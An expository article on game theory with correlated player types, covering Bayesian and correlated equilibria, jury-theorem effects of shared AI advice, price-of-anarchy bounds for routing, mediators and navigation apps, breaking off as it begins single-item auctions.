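# Game theory for populations of agents with correlated types

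## What changes when players' types are correlated

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players may be people, firms or computer programs. Game theorists describe each player by its available actions and its payoff, a number that measures how well an outcome suits it. Players rarely know everything about one another. A bidder at an auction, for example, knows what a painting is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to another bidder. Game theorists assign probabilities to whatever a player cannot see. To simplify games with many players, they usually assume that one player's private characteristics give no information about another's.

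If players' types are independent, individual quirks and mistakes cancel out in a large crowd, so the crowd as a whole is almost predictable even though no member of it is. In many real populations, however, types are correlated. Commuters from one suburb want to reach the same offices at the same hour, and depositors at a bank hear the same rumour. Growing numbers of people and firms also take advice from the same few AI models, so strangers can make the same mistake at the same time.

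### Types, priors and equilibrium

When two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs, the right price for firm A depends on what A believes about B's costs, what A thinks B believes about A's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by imagining a lottery before the first move that draws a type for each player. A player's type covers everything it privately knows or is, including its costs, tastes, resources, available options and information about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but all players know and start from the same probability distribution over all types, called the common prior. A game with this structure is a Bayesian game. Harsanyi also offered a second reading, better suited to large populations, in which chance picks each player from a pool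 that mixes individuals of different types.

A strategy assigns an action to every type the player might turn out to have. A Bayes–Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player, knowing only its own type, gains by deviating alone. Written out, roughly as Roughgarden (2014), in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, has it, the condition is

E[ uᵢ(tᵢ; aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | tᵢ ] ≥ E[ uᵢ(tᵢ; a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | tᵢ ]

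for every player i, every type tᵢ and every alternative action a′ᵢ. Here u is the payoff, aᵢ is what the player's strategy prescribes and a₋ᵢ is what everyone else does. The part to watch is the bar followed by tᵢ. The player averages over the others' types using the odds that hold given its own type, and if types are correlated, those odds shift with the type.

Some numbers for the two firms show how much this can matter. Each firm has high costs with probability one half. A low-cost firm does best by cutting its price, whatever its rival does. A high-cost firm earns 3 if it cuts. If it holds its price it earns 4 when the rival holds too, and 0 when the rival cuts. Here are two priors for this game:

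| Costs of A and B | Product prior | Correlated prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both high | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| A high, B low | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| A low, B high | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| both low | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Under the product prior, the probability of each pair of types is the product of their separate probabilities. A high-cost firm then faces a low-cost rival half the time. Even if a high-cost rival were certain to hold, holding would earn the firm 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average, which is less than the 3 it would earn by cutting. So in the only equilibrium, every firm cuts.

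Now suppose both firms buy from the same supplier, which gives the correlated prior. Each firm still has high costs half the time, so data on that frequency alone could not distinguish this market from the earlier one. But a firm with high costs now believes there is a 90% chance that its rival's costs are high too. This creates a new equilibrium in which high-cost firms hold and low-cost firms cut, since holding is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to a high-cost firm. The old equilibrium, in which both firms always cut, also survives, because holding against a rival that is certain to cut still earns nothing.

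Harsanyi's lottery allows any joint distribution of types, so independence is an extra restriction on his model. The common prior is a separate assumption. Players may instead start from different priors, a case Harsanyi called "inconsistent" in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*.

### What a population can share

"Correlated" covers several different situations, and they call for different models.

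Players in a population can share preferences or circumstances, as the two firms share a supplier. The natural model is a correlated prior, and the simplest way to build one is to give every type a common component: tᵢ = c + eᵢ, where c is the same for all players and eᵢ is private to player i. The types are independent given c, but the players do not know c, so each uses its own type to make inferences about c and therefore about the other players' types.

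A population can also share errors. Suppose the players want to know a quantity θ, such as the true value of an oil field, and each receives a signal xᵢ = θ + η + eᵢ. Averaging many signals cancels out the private errors eᵢ but not the shared error η. The signals would be correlated even if η were zero, because they all depend on θ, and that correlation is harmless. But when η is present, a player cannot separate it from θ, even after seeing everyone's signals.

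People can make the same errors without any contact with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) discusses voters who cast secret ballots and have never spoken to each other. Their votes are still correlated if they saw the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot and noisy room.

Two players who follow the same strategy but have independent types will take independent actions, so a shared decision rule alone produces no correlation. But if both players apply the rule to the same input, their actions match exactly. An adviser who chooses for many clients at once can also coordinate their actions in ways that no client could alone. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats that adviser as the real player. In its model, a few providers, such as AI companies, each instruct a population of clients,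 and the clients are matched with one another at random in many copies of the same game. Online advertising already works somewhat like this, since one bidding platform may act for several advertisers who want the same slot.

For games played once, Shaki and colleagues find that shared instructions change the equilibria only if some provider may advise more than one role in the same encounter. If one model advises only buyers and another advises only sellers, the possible aggregate outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game (a Nash equilibrium is the same idea as Bayes–Nash, without the private types). So even if one system guides a million clients on one side of a market, that alone does not change the equilibria. The result depends on two strong assumptions, that clients obey and that each provider maximises the total payoff of its own clients. Shaki and colleagues call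 this forward-looking, since developers today mostly optimise a model's answers for one user at a time.

### Correlated equilibrium and the game of Chicken

Players can also make their actions depend on each other through a signal that has nothing to do with costs or values. The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the relevant concept, correlated equilibrium, in 1974, and the standard illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can yield or dare. With the payoffs that Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used, the game looks like this (first driver's payoff first):

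| | Second yields | Second dares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one driver dares and the other yields. In a third, both randomise independently. If the other driver yields with probability q, yielding earns 6q + 2(1 − q) and daring earns 7q. These are equal at q = 2/3, and each driver then expects 14/3, or about 4.67. The drivers crash one time in nine.

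Suppose a referee draws one of three cards, each with probability 1/3: both yield, only the first dares, or only the second dares. The referee tells each driver only their own instruction. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other has been told to yield, so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. A driver who hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so obeying earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and daring earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore want to obey, so they never crash, and each has an expected payoff of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

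The referee is a correlation device, a source of signals that lets players' actions depend on each other without communication. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of recommendations from such a device that each player wants to follow if the others do. In symbols, if the device recommends the pair (j, k) with probability pⱼₖ, then for every action j it might recommend to the first player and every alternative q,

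Σₖ pⱼₖ (hⱼₖ − h_qₖ) ≥ 0,

where h is that player's payoff, and likewise for the second player. These conditions are linear in the probabilities, which makes correlated equilibria easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

The instructions must be private. If both drivers watched one coin toss and took turns daring by it, each would average 4.5, less than they get by randomising independently. The gain comes from the card that tells both to yield, and a driver who could see that card would dare. For the same reason, no device can give each driver 6. The highest equal payoff it can give them is 5.25, which requires drawing the "both yield" card half the time.

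A device can also leave the drivers worse off as a pair than any Nash equilibrium of the game would. Suppose it recommends a crash with probability 1/5 and each of the one-sided outcomes with probability 2/5. A driver told to dare is indifferent between obeying and not, a driver told to yield strictly prefers to obey, and each expects a payoff of 3.6.

Aumann's main theorem of 1987 shows that a correlated equilibrium does not need a physical device such as a referee or a traffic light. If the players share a prior, and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, then the probabilities an outside observer would assign to their actions form a correlated equilibrium. The correlation can come from anything in the players' pasts. In Aumann's example, two players went to the same business school. A third player who does not know what the school teaches will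 expect the two to act alike without colluding, but will not be able to guess what they will do.

Another of Aumann's examples, with three players, shows how correlation can raise everyone's payoff. The first two players both go one way or both go the other, with equal probability. The third can choose an option that pays all three players 2 whenever the first two match, or bet on which way they will match and earn 3 if it is right. Because it doesn't know which way they will go, the bet has an expected payoff of only 1.5, so it takes the cooperative option and everyone gets 2. If the players randomised independently, no equilibrium would give any of them more than 1. The cooperative arrangement would collapse if the third player learned which way the other two would go, because it would then bet.

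Correlated types therefore differ from correlation devices. A firm's high costs would affect its profits even if it had no rivals, whereas the instruction "dare" in a game of chicken is useful to a driver only because the other driver's instruction came from the same draw. A shared model (one AI model or algorithm from which several players take their decisions or advice) can both correlate players' types and act as a correlation device. When it overvalues a house, every client who asks receives a signal with the same error, so their types are correlated. When it picks the same one of two equally good roads for everyone, it acts as a correlation device. Better training data would help with the overvalued house, but a perfectly accurate model could still send everyone down the same road.

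### What correlation does to averages

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the best-known result on the wisdom of crowds. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. For example, if 101 independent advisers answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

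The advisers' answers become correlated if, with probability 0.3, they all repeat one shared answer that is right 60% of the time, and otherwise they answer independently as before. Each adviser is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is now right with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.98, or about 87%. Adding more advisers barely helps, because as their number grows, the second term approaches 0.7 and the total approaches only 88%.

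Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of loss, due to Leslie Kish. If n answers have the same variance and an average pairwise correlation ρ, their mean varies as much as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers would. In the example ρ is 0.3, so the 101 advisers are worth 101/31, or about 3.3. The ceiling as n grows is 1/ρ, again about 3.3. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine AI models judging the same texts and arrived at the figure in the title.

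The effective number of advisers describes how much an average fluctuates, but a majority's accuracy depends on the whole pattern of dependence. The group with 3.3 effective advisers has a correct majority 87% of the time, while three independent advisers of the same quality have one only 65% of the time. Accuracy can also be much lower at the same effective number. Suppose each adviser independently copies a shared source with probability 0.55 and otherwise forms an independent judgment, and that the source and these judgments are each right 60% of the time. The pairwise correlation is still 0.3 and the effective number is still 3.3. But when the source is wrong, each adviser is right only 27% of the time, so a majority of 101 is almost always wrong too. The majority is therefore right about 60% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

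This example also shows why conditioning on the common causes does not restore Condorcet's conclusion. Given the shared source, the votes are independent again, as the theorem requires. But the theorem also requires voters to be right more often than wrong, and they are not when the source misleads them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and concludes that large groups can be more reliable than small ones but never infallible.

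Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, encountered the measurement problem in real data. Their panel of 32 AI judges was equivalent to about 2 effective votes when they counted errors against a single correct label, and to between 4 and 6.5, depending on the task, when they measured the variety in the judges' deviations from human opinion. An effective number is therefore hard to interpret unless its purpose is stated.

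In games, the fluctuation itself often matters. Suppose 10,000 people each go to the beach with probability 0.6. If they decide independently, attendance will be 6,000 give or take about 50, and anyone who dislikes crowds can treat it as a known number. With a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the typical deviation is about 2,700. Someone deciding whether to go now has to guess how large the crowd will be, and her own wish to go is evidence that it will be large.

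### Prediction, efficiency and stability

An equilibrium can be poor for the group as a whole. The usual measure of this is the price of anarchy, which is how many times worse the worst equilibrium is than the best possible outcome. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal. If commuters spend a total of 150 hours a day travelling in the worst equilibrium and would spend 100 under the best assignment of routes, the price of anarchy is 1.5. When outcomes are measured by welfare, it is often easier to use the inverse, called the efficiency guarantee, which is the share of the best possible welfare that the worst equilibrium reaches. In Chicken, the best total is 12 and the worst Nash equilibrium yields 9, so the guarantee is 75%. If all correlated equilibria are included, the worst total falls to 7.2 and the guarantee to 60%.

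In a Bayesian game, both sides of the ratio are expectations over the prior, which may or may not be a product. Roughgarden defines one price of anarchy for the worst product prior and another for the worst prior of any kind. The second is at least as bad as the first, because it also covers product priors, but it is harder to determine how much worse it can be. For independent types, Roughgarden proved an "extension theorem", which says that if a bound on the loss is proved for public types using a certain standard style of proof, the same bound holds when types are private. There is no such general theorem for correlated types.

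The proof considers a player who would like to switch to its part in the best possible outcome but doesn't know what that part is, because it can't see the others' types. The player therefore draws types for the others at random from the prior and acts as if they were real. If types are independent, the sampled types have the same distribution as the real ones whatever the player's own type is, and the bound follows. If types are correlated, the distribution of the others' real types depends on the player's own type, so the argument fails at that step. It can be repaired when a player's part in the best outcome depends only on its own type, since the player then doesn't need to sample the others' types.

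The price of anarchy is a worst-case measure, so it can miss changes that matter. Correlation gave the two firms a second equilibrium, in which a high-cost firm earns 3.6 on average, up from 3. This calculation leaves out their customers, who would prefer the price cuts. The worst equilibrium is still the one where both firms cut prices. It therefore makes sense to study prediction separately from efficiency, by asking which equilibria exist, whether there is only one, and what an observer should expect to see.

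A separate question is whether an equilibrium is stable, meaning that play returns to it after a disturbance. When a firm has a 90% chance of having the same costs as a rival, a high-cost firm wants to hold its price only if it expects high-cost rivals to hold theirs at least five times in six. If a scare pushes that expectation below five in six, cutting becomes the better choice, and each firm that cuts gives the others more reason to follow. If the chance of matching costs falls below 75%, the high-price equilibrium disappears, even though nothing about either firm individually has changed.

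## Drivers choosing routes: how correlated trips multiply the cost of selfish choice

Many of the first results on the price of anarchy concerned traffic. Each driver takes their own quickest route and ignores the delay they cause to others, so drivers can spend more total time on the road than they would if a planner chose their routes. If delays rise linearly with traffic, the expected total time is at most 2.5 times the minimum when trips are independent, but there is no limit on this ratio when trips are correlated.

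### The routing game when trips are public

Each of n drivers on a road network has an origin and a destination and picks one path between them. The delay on a road is ax + b, where x is the number of drivers on it and a and b are nonnegative constants. A driver's cost is the sum of the delays along the path, and the total cost is the sum of all drivers' costs. We first assume that every driver knows everyone else's trip.

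Lecture slides by Scarsini contain a small example with four drivers and three towns, U, V and W. The roads from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V each have a delay equal to the number of cars on them. The roads from V and W back to U take no time. The drivers want to go from U to V, from U to W, from V to W and from W to V.

If all four take the direct road, each has a delay of 1 and the total is 4, which is the minimum. Suppose instead that they all go through the third town. The two roads out of U then carry two cars each, and the two roads between V and W carry one each. The drivers who start at U have a delay of 2 + 1 = 3, the other two have a delay of 2, and the total is 10. Yet no one gains by switching. The driver going from U to V would be the third car on the direct road, so her delay would still be 3. The driver going from V to W would be the second car on the direct road, so her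 delay would still be 2. This is therefore an equilibrium too, and its total delay is 10/4 = 5/2 times the minimum.

The direct routes are also an equilibrium, but the price of anarchy doesn't reflect this because it measures only the worst equilibrium. The price of stability measures how many times worse the best equilibrium is than the best possible outcome. In this example the price of anarchy is 5/2 and the price of stability is 1.

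No network with straight-line delays has a price of anarchy above 5/2. The proof is short, and everything later in this section depends on it. Take one road, and let y be the number of drivers who use it in the best routing and z the number who use it in equilibrium. Imagine that each driver, acting alone, considers leaving their equilibrium path for their path in the best routing. On this road y drivers would consider being there, and each would find at most z + 1 cars, counting their own. If the delay equals the number of cars, their hypothetical delays on this road add up to at most y(z + 1). For whole numbers it is always true that

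y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Here y² is the total delay on the road in the best routing and z² is the total in equilibrium. Adding up over all roads, the hypothetical switches would cost the drivers at most 5/3 of the optimal total plus 1/3 of the equilibrium total. No driver gains by switching, so the equilibrium total cannot be larger than that. Hence

equilibrium ≤ (5/3) optimum + (1/3) equilibrium,

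which rearranges to equilibrium ≤ (5/2) optimum. In the four-driver network the inequality is exact on every road that has a delay (y is 1 and z is 1 or 2), which is why that example reaches the bound.

A game is smooth if an inequality of this kind, with some constants λ and μ in place of 5/3 and 1/3, holds for every pair of outcomes, whether or not they are equilibria. The price of anarchy is then at most λ/(1 − μ). Roughgarden proved in earlier work that the same bound covers randomised play and correlated equilibria, because the argument uses the equilibrium condition only once per driver. So a correlation device alone cannot raise the loss above 5/2 while trips are public.

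### Private trips and the line that needs independence

When each driver's trip is private, the trip is her type, and her path in the best routing depends on trips she cannot see. In Roughgarden's proof she therefore imagines them, as described earlier. The real trips are denoted t and the imagined ones s. The proof has three steps.

1. Driver i, with trip tᵢ, draws imaginary trips s₋ᵢ for the others from the prior, works out the best routing for (tᵢ, s₋ᵢ), and considers taking her own path in it. In equilibrium she cannot gain by this, so her expected cost is at most the expected cost of that path *against the traffic that the real trips t₋ᵢ produce*.
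2. Swap the real and imaginary trips of the others. Her expected cost is now at most that of her path in the best routing for the *real* trips, against the traffic that the *imaginary* trips produce.
3. Add up over drivers. Everyone's path now comes from one and the same best routing, and everyone faces traffic from one and the same equilibrium. The smoothness inequality applies, and the 5/2 bound follows as before.

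Only step 2 requires independence, because the other drivers' real trips must still have the same distribution as their imaginary ones once we fix driver i's own trip.

If she drew the imaginary trips from the distribution conditional on her own trip, the swap would work, but only for her. Drivers with different trips would have to draw from different distributions, so they would no longer all face the same imaginary traffic, and step 3 would have no single traffic pattern to apply the inequality to.

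Step 3 also requires a slightly stronger smoothness condition than the public version did, because the best routing and the equilibrium traffic now belong to two unrelated sets of trips. Routing games satisfy this condition because the inequality compares two counts of cars on a road and holds wherever those cars are going.

This is the extension theorem for routing. Since 5/2 is the worst case even when trips are public, private information does not worsen the guarantee. Roughgarden also let drivers bring different amounts of traffic, for example one car or a fleet of lorries, which raises the bound only to about 2.62. This bound holds even if a driver's load is correlated with her own trip, provided that different drivers remain independent. *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* (Syrgkanis, 2018) independently proves an extension theorem by a similar exchange of real and imagined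 types, and lists relaxing the independence assumption as future work.

Independent uncertainty can even lower the bound. *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2019) studies drivers whose trips are public but who each stay at home independently with some probability. If every driver travels with probability p, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 for p up to 1/4, reaches 5/3 at p = 1/2, and rises to 5/2 as p approaches 1. The price of stability is also 4/3 for p up to 1/4 and then rises to about 1.58.

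Cominetti and colleagues compare equilibrium with a weaker benchmark than Roughgarden does. Their planner must assign routes before learning who will travel, while Roughgarden's knows every trip. When trips are correlated, the result depends heavily on which planner is used.

### Roughgarden's example: a private road that nobody can identify

Roughgarden's counterexample has n drivers, where n is a perfect square, and n + √n parallel roads. The delay on each road equals the number of cars on it. First, √n randomly chosen roads become shared, and then each driver is randomly assigned one of the remaining n roads as a private road. A driver can use only the shared roads and her own private road. She knows which √n + 1 roads these are, but not which one is private.

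In one example, 10,000 drivers choose among 10,100 roads, of which 100 are shared and the rest are private. Each driver has 101 options: the 100 shared roads and their own private road. In the best routing, every driver takes their private road and has a delay of 1, so the total delay is 10,000.

In one equilibrium, every driver picks a road at random from her list. Consider a shared road. Each of the other 9,999 drivers is on it with probability 1/101, so on average it carries 99 of them, and a driver who joins has an expected delay of 100. On her private road the delay would be 1. Since her list has 100 shared roads and one private one, the road she picks has an expected delay of

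(100 × 100 + 1)/101 ≈ 99.

Every road on the list looks the same to her, so choosing at random is an equilibrium. The expected total is about 990,000, which is 99 times the optimum. For n drivers the ratio is (n + 1)/(√n + 1), which is 5/2 for nine drivers and 3.4 for 16, and it grows roughly as √n.

Each driver's list, taken alone, is a random set of 101 of the 10,100 roads, so surveying drivers one at a time could not show whether their lists are correlated. If the lists were instead drawn independently and everyone again picked at random from their own, each of the other 9,999 drivers would be equally likely to take any of the 10,100 roads. The expected delay on any road would then be 1 + 9,999/10,100, or about 2. Drivers following the same rule would therefore lose less than a factor of 2, compared with a factor of 99 when the lists are correlated.

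Imagining the others' trips does not help here. A driver who imagines lists consistent with her own is guessing which of her roads is private, and she is right one time in 101, the same rate as in equilibrium.

### How much of the loss is due to selfishness?

Selfishness causes surprisingly little of the loss in this example. Suppose the drivers were public-spirited and could agree beforehand on any plan in which each driver's route depended only on her own list. Under any such plan, a driver ends up on her private road one time in 101, because given her list, each road on it is equally likely to be the private one. On average, then, about 99 drivers take their private roads and the other 9,901 take the 100 shared ones. Even if they spread out evenly there, the total is at least 9,901²/100, or about 980,000. Selfish drivers reach 990,000. Selfishness therefore adds about 1%, and nearly all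 the rest of the loss comes from drivers not knowing each other's lists. For the same reason, the price of stability is at least 98, so choosing a better equilibrium would not help.

Fujii (2025), in *The power of mediators*, turned this distinction into a general theory for games with submodular welfare. Welfare is submodular if an action adds less when others have already acted: for any set of actions X contained in a larger set Y, and any further action u,

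f(X + u) − f(X) ≥ f(Y + u) − f(Y).

For example, when volunteers choose tasks, the first to take a task gets it done, and a second adds nothing. Fujii also assumes that extra actions never reduce welfare, that payoffs add up to no more than total welfare, and that each player's payoff is at least what that player adds to the total.

Fujii's main tool is the strategy representability gap, which is the welfare from the best plan in which each player acts only on its own type, divided by the welfare from the best plan in which everyone acts on everyone's types. The gap doesn't include any loss from selfishness. With independent types, it is at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%. With correlated types, the worst case is of order 1/√n.

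The 63% comes from collisions. Suppose n volunteers face n tasks, and each can do only a small random selection of them. Someone who saw all the selections could almost certainly assign each volunteer a different task. Volunteers who see only their own selections can do no better than spread themselves over the tasks more or less at random, so some choose the same task and about 1/e of the tasks, or 37%, are left undone.

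Fujii's correlated example is a close relative of Roughgarden's. Each of n volunteers has a list with √n lines and one task on each line. On one special line, every volunteer has a different task. On each of the other lines, they all have the same task. Nobody knows which line is special. With 10,000 volunteers, a planner who saw all the lists would get 10,000 tasks done. Volunteers who see only their own lists pick the special line one time in 100, which gets about 100 tasks done. Everyone else adds at most another 100, for a total of about 200 tasks, or 2% of what the planner achieves. Fujii also proved that in any game in this class with 10,000 players, the best plan in which players act only on their own types achieves at least about 0.28% of the full-information optimum.

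Submodularity matters here because the gap can fall to order 1/n if the value of an action can depend directly on other players' types. At that gap, n players acting on their own types achieve about as much as one informed player would.

In equilibrium, selfish players achieve at least half the welfare of the best own-type plan for every prior, however correlated. The proof still works under correlation because each player's part in such a plan depends only on its own type. (The next section makes more use of this for auctions.) Any loss that grows with the population therefore comes from players' lack of information about each other's types.

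### What a mediator can repair

A mediator who collects information from players and advises them might help when players lack information about each other. Fujii compared three situations: no mediator, a mediator who has to ask players for their types and may hear lies, and one who already knows the types or can check them. The table shows the share of the best possible welfare that equilibrium is guaranteed to reach. The rows for the best equilibrium give the inverse of the price of stability, and they apply when each player's payoff equals what it adds to welfare.

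| | No mediator | Mediator must ask | Mediator knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst equilibrium, independent types | 0.50 | 0.50 | between 0.32 and 0.44 |
| Worst equilibrium, correlated types | order 1/√n | order 1/√n | order 1/√n |
| Best equilibrium, independent types | 0.63 | at most 0.80 | 1 |
| Best equilibrium, correlated types | order 1/√n | at most 0.80 | 1 |

A mediator who knows the types can remove the whole loss if each player's payoff equals its contribution to total welfare. The arrangement with the highest welfare is then an equilibrium once the types are known, because a player who gained by moving would also raise total welfare, which is already at its maximum. Players are therefore willing to follow that arrangement when the mediator recommends it. If payoffs can exceed contributions, even the best equilibrium may reach only half of the optimal welfare.

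But a mediator could also give advice no better than what the players would do unaided. They would have no reason to disobey it, so with correlated types the worst case stays at order 1/√n. With independent types, a mediator who knows the types can make the worst case worse than it is without one. In Fujii's example, half the players are each stuck with one random task. The other half can choose any task, and they take all the credit for any task they share with a stuck player. A malicious mediator sends each free player to a task that a stuck player is already doing. The free players obey because they expect just as much competition anywhere else. Welfare falls to 44% of the optimum, below the 50% that holds without a mediator.

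A mediator who has to ask players for their types may get false reports. Fujii's example has two players. The first must do either a task worth 2 or a nearly worthless one, and only it knows which. The second can do both of those tasks or a separate one worth 1. Ideally, the second player would do the separate task when the first has the task worth 2, and the other two tasks otherwise. But the first player always earns more when the second does the separate task, so it will report whatever brings that about. The mediator therefore has to give advice that ignores the report, and welfare drops to 4/5 of the optimum. Nobody yet knows how low welfare in the best equilibrium can fall with this kind of mediator.

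Players can reach such equilibria by learning. Fujii (2025), in *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games*, designed a procedure for repeated play in which players eventually have no regrets, including regrets over not having lied about their types. Play then converges to the equilibria possible when a mediator has to ask players for their types.

One player's report decides everything in that two-player example, but a single driver in a city has far less influence. For large groups of drivers, Rogers and Roth (2013), in *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games*, designed a mediator that they compared to a GPS device. Drivers can choose not to report their trips, lie about them, or ignore the suggested route. The mediator simulates drivers switching to better routes one after another, using only deliberately noisy counts of the cars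 on each road. One driver's report therefore has almost no effect on the advice others receive, so the driver might as well be honest. If the mediator simply computed an equilibrium from the reports, one false report could change everybody's advice and perhaps clear a road for the liar.

Rogers and Roth proved that honest reporting and obedience form an approximate equilibrium for any prior, correlated or not, and that the resulting traffic is close to an equilibrium of the game with public trips. When delays are linear in traffic, the 5/2 bound therefore holds again, up to an error that shrinks as the game grows.

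Even a small error can matter here, because delays are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In Roughgarden's example with 10,000 drivers, a road with 100 cars has 1% of the delay of a road that carries everybody, so an error of 1% on that scale would be enough to hide the hundredfold loss. That example hardly needs a sophisticated mediator, though. If any two drivers compared their lists, the roads in common would be exactly the shared ones, so each driver would know her private road.

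In these cases, the advice helps because of the information it contains. Coordination without new information does little in heavy traffic. *Correlated Equilibria in Large Anonymous Bayesian Games* (2021) proves that, in a broad class of congestion games without private types, the welfare gain from a mediator's coordination tends to zero as each player's effect on the others becomes negligible.

### Milder kinds of correlation

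A bound that covers every correlated prior has to cover Roughgarden's very contrived one. Real trips are correlated in more ordinary ways, for instance because a football match or a snowstorm changes how many people travel. Correa, Hoeksma and Schröder studied that kind of correlation in *Network congestion games are robust to variable demand* (2019). In their model, every group of drivers has a fixed origin and destination, and only the set of groups that travel on a given day is random. The groups' decisions to travel may be correlated in any way.

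The usual upper bounds still hold: 5/2 for individual drivers and 4/3 when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. But they compare selfish routing with the best fixed plan, in which each group keeps to the same routes whoever else is travelling. As with Fujii's own-type plans, no driver has to imagine anyone else's trip.

Against a planner who knows each day's traffic, the bound fails even here. Suppose there are two parallel roads. On the first the delay equals the traffic, and the second always takes 1. There are 10,000 groups, each amounting to 0.01 units of traffic. Almost every day exactly one group travels, but one day in a million they all do, and traffic reaches 100. A group that finds itself travelling knows that this is slightly suspicious, and puts the chance of a surge at about 1 in 101. The expected delay on the first road, if everyone uses it, is then

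(100/101) × 0.01 + (1/101) × 100 ≈ 1,

the same as on the second road. So in equilibrium nearly everyone takes the first road, and on the rare surge day they all sit in a delay of nearly 100 while the other road would have taken 1. An informed planner would send almost all of them the other way that day. The average cost in equilibrium is about 50 times what that planner would achieve, yet by the theorem no more than 4/3 of what any fixed plan could.

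The result also depends on drivers correctly inferring the distribution of demand from the fact that they are travelling. Wang, Doan and Chen found in 2014 that the price of anarchy could grow without limit as demand became more variable. Correa and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different assumptions about drivers' beliefs. In the earlier model drivers use the overall distribution of demand, while in theirs each group uses the distribution on days when it travels.

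Evidence from real road networks is reassuring so far. Correa and colleagues cite a 2017 study of travel behaviour in Singapore as a sign that the price of anarchy in practice is not too large. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2020) report in *When is selfish routing bad?* that empirical studies put it close to 1 in both light and heavy traffic, but they also prove that it need not be, even on a network with three roads. Commuters' trips are surely correlated, so these findings suggest that commuting is not much like Roughgarden's example. One likely reason is that commuters use the same roads every day and soon learn which are crowded.

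### When many drivers use the same navigation app

Navigation apps add another kind of correlation. Even if their trips are unrelated, drivers who use the same app get routes from the same algorithm and traffic data. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trips from GPS records and requested routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. A share of the simulated drivers followed the app, and the rest took approximately the fastest route, with random errors that differed from driver to driver. They raised the share following the app from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and ran each case ten times.

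As more drivers followed the app, they collectively used fewer roads. At full adoption, they used 12 to 14% fewer road segments in Florence, 4 to 7% fewer in Milan and 10 to 14% fewer in Rome than without the app. At low adoption, the number of segments used rose very slightly. Using several apps instead of one made little difference because the routes from two services overlapped by 76% on average.

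Whether this concentration did harm depended on the city and how busy the roads were. The researchers measured carbon dioxide, which in their model reflects congestion and stop-and-go driving. In light traffic, the apps mostly reduced emissions. In heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut them by 19 to 22% at full adoption. In Rome, where the apps sent drivers to major roads that were already busy, the benefit peaked at 20 to 70% adoption, depending on the service. Beyond that point it shrank, and with four of the six services emissions ended up higher than with no app, by 0.5% for TomTom's fastest routes and 9.1% for Bing Maps.

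An artificial grid city helps explain the difference. When all the cars had the same origin and destination, emissions kept falling even as route diversity fell, but the reductions levelled off when two streams of traffic had to cross in the middle. Sending many drivers the same way is harmful mainly when their routes interfere with each other.

These effects are far smaller than a factor of 99, and they are not prices of anarchy, because the baseline is drivers who make their own mistakes, not the best possible routing. The simulation also used routes for typical traffic conditions, so the apps could not react to the jams they caused. Cornacchia and colleagues think that feedback between apps and drivers would make the concentration worse. It seems at least as possible that live traffic data would relieve some of it by steering later drivers away from roads that were already full. In a Google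 simulation of Salt Lake City, which they cite, Google's routing cut average travel time by 6.5%.

App providers are also unusually well placed to act as mediators, because their users tell them where they are going. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that the apps still optimise each request separately, reasoning that a provider can neither enforce nor predict compliance. Rogers and Roth show that a mediator that cannot enforce its advice can still bring drivers close to an equilibrium of the game with public trips. Achieving the best possible routing is harder, because some drivers would have to accept a slower route to benefit the rest.

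## Bidders with correlated values: efficiency, revenue and what can be predicted

Correlation between trips can multiply the inefficiency of selfish routing without limit. Correlated values reduce efficiency far less in an auction for a single item. The worst equilibrium reaches 63% of the best possible welfare, compared with 86% when values are independent. This guarantee fails when a seller auctions many items at once. Correlation also affects who gets the gains. In theory, a seller who knows how the bidders' values are correlated can take the entire surplus, but few real auctions satisfy the assumptions behind this result.

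### Selling a single item

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others. The highest bidder gets the item and pays what it bid. A bidder's value is the most it would pay, so the winner earns its value minus its bid, and everyone else earns nothing. Total welfare equals the winner's value, because it includes the seller's revenue and the payment cancels out.

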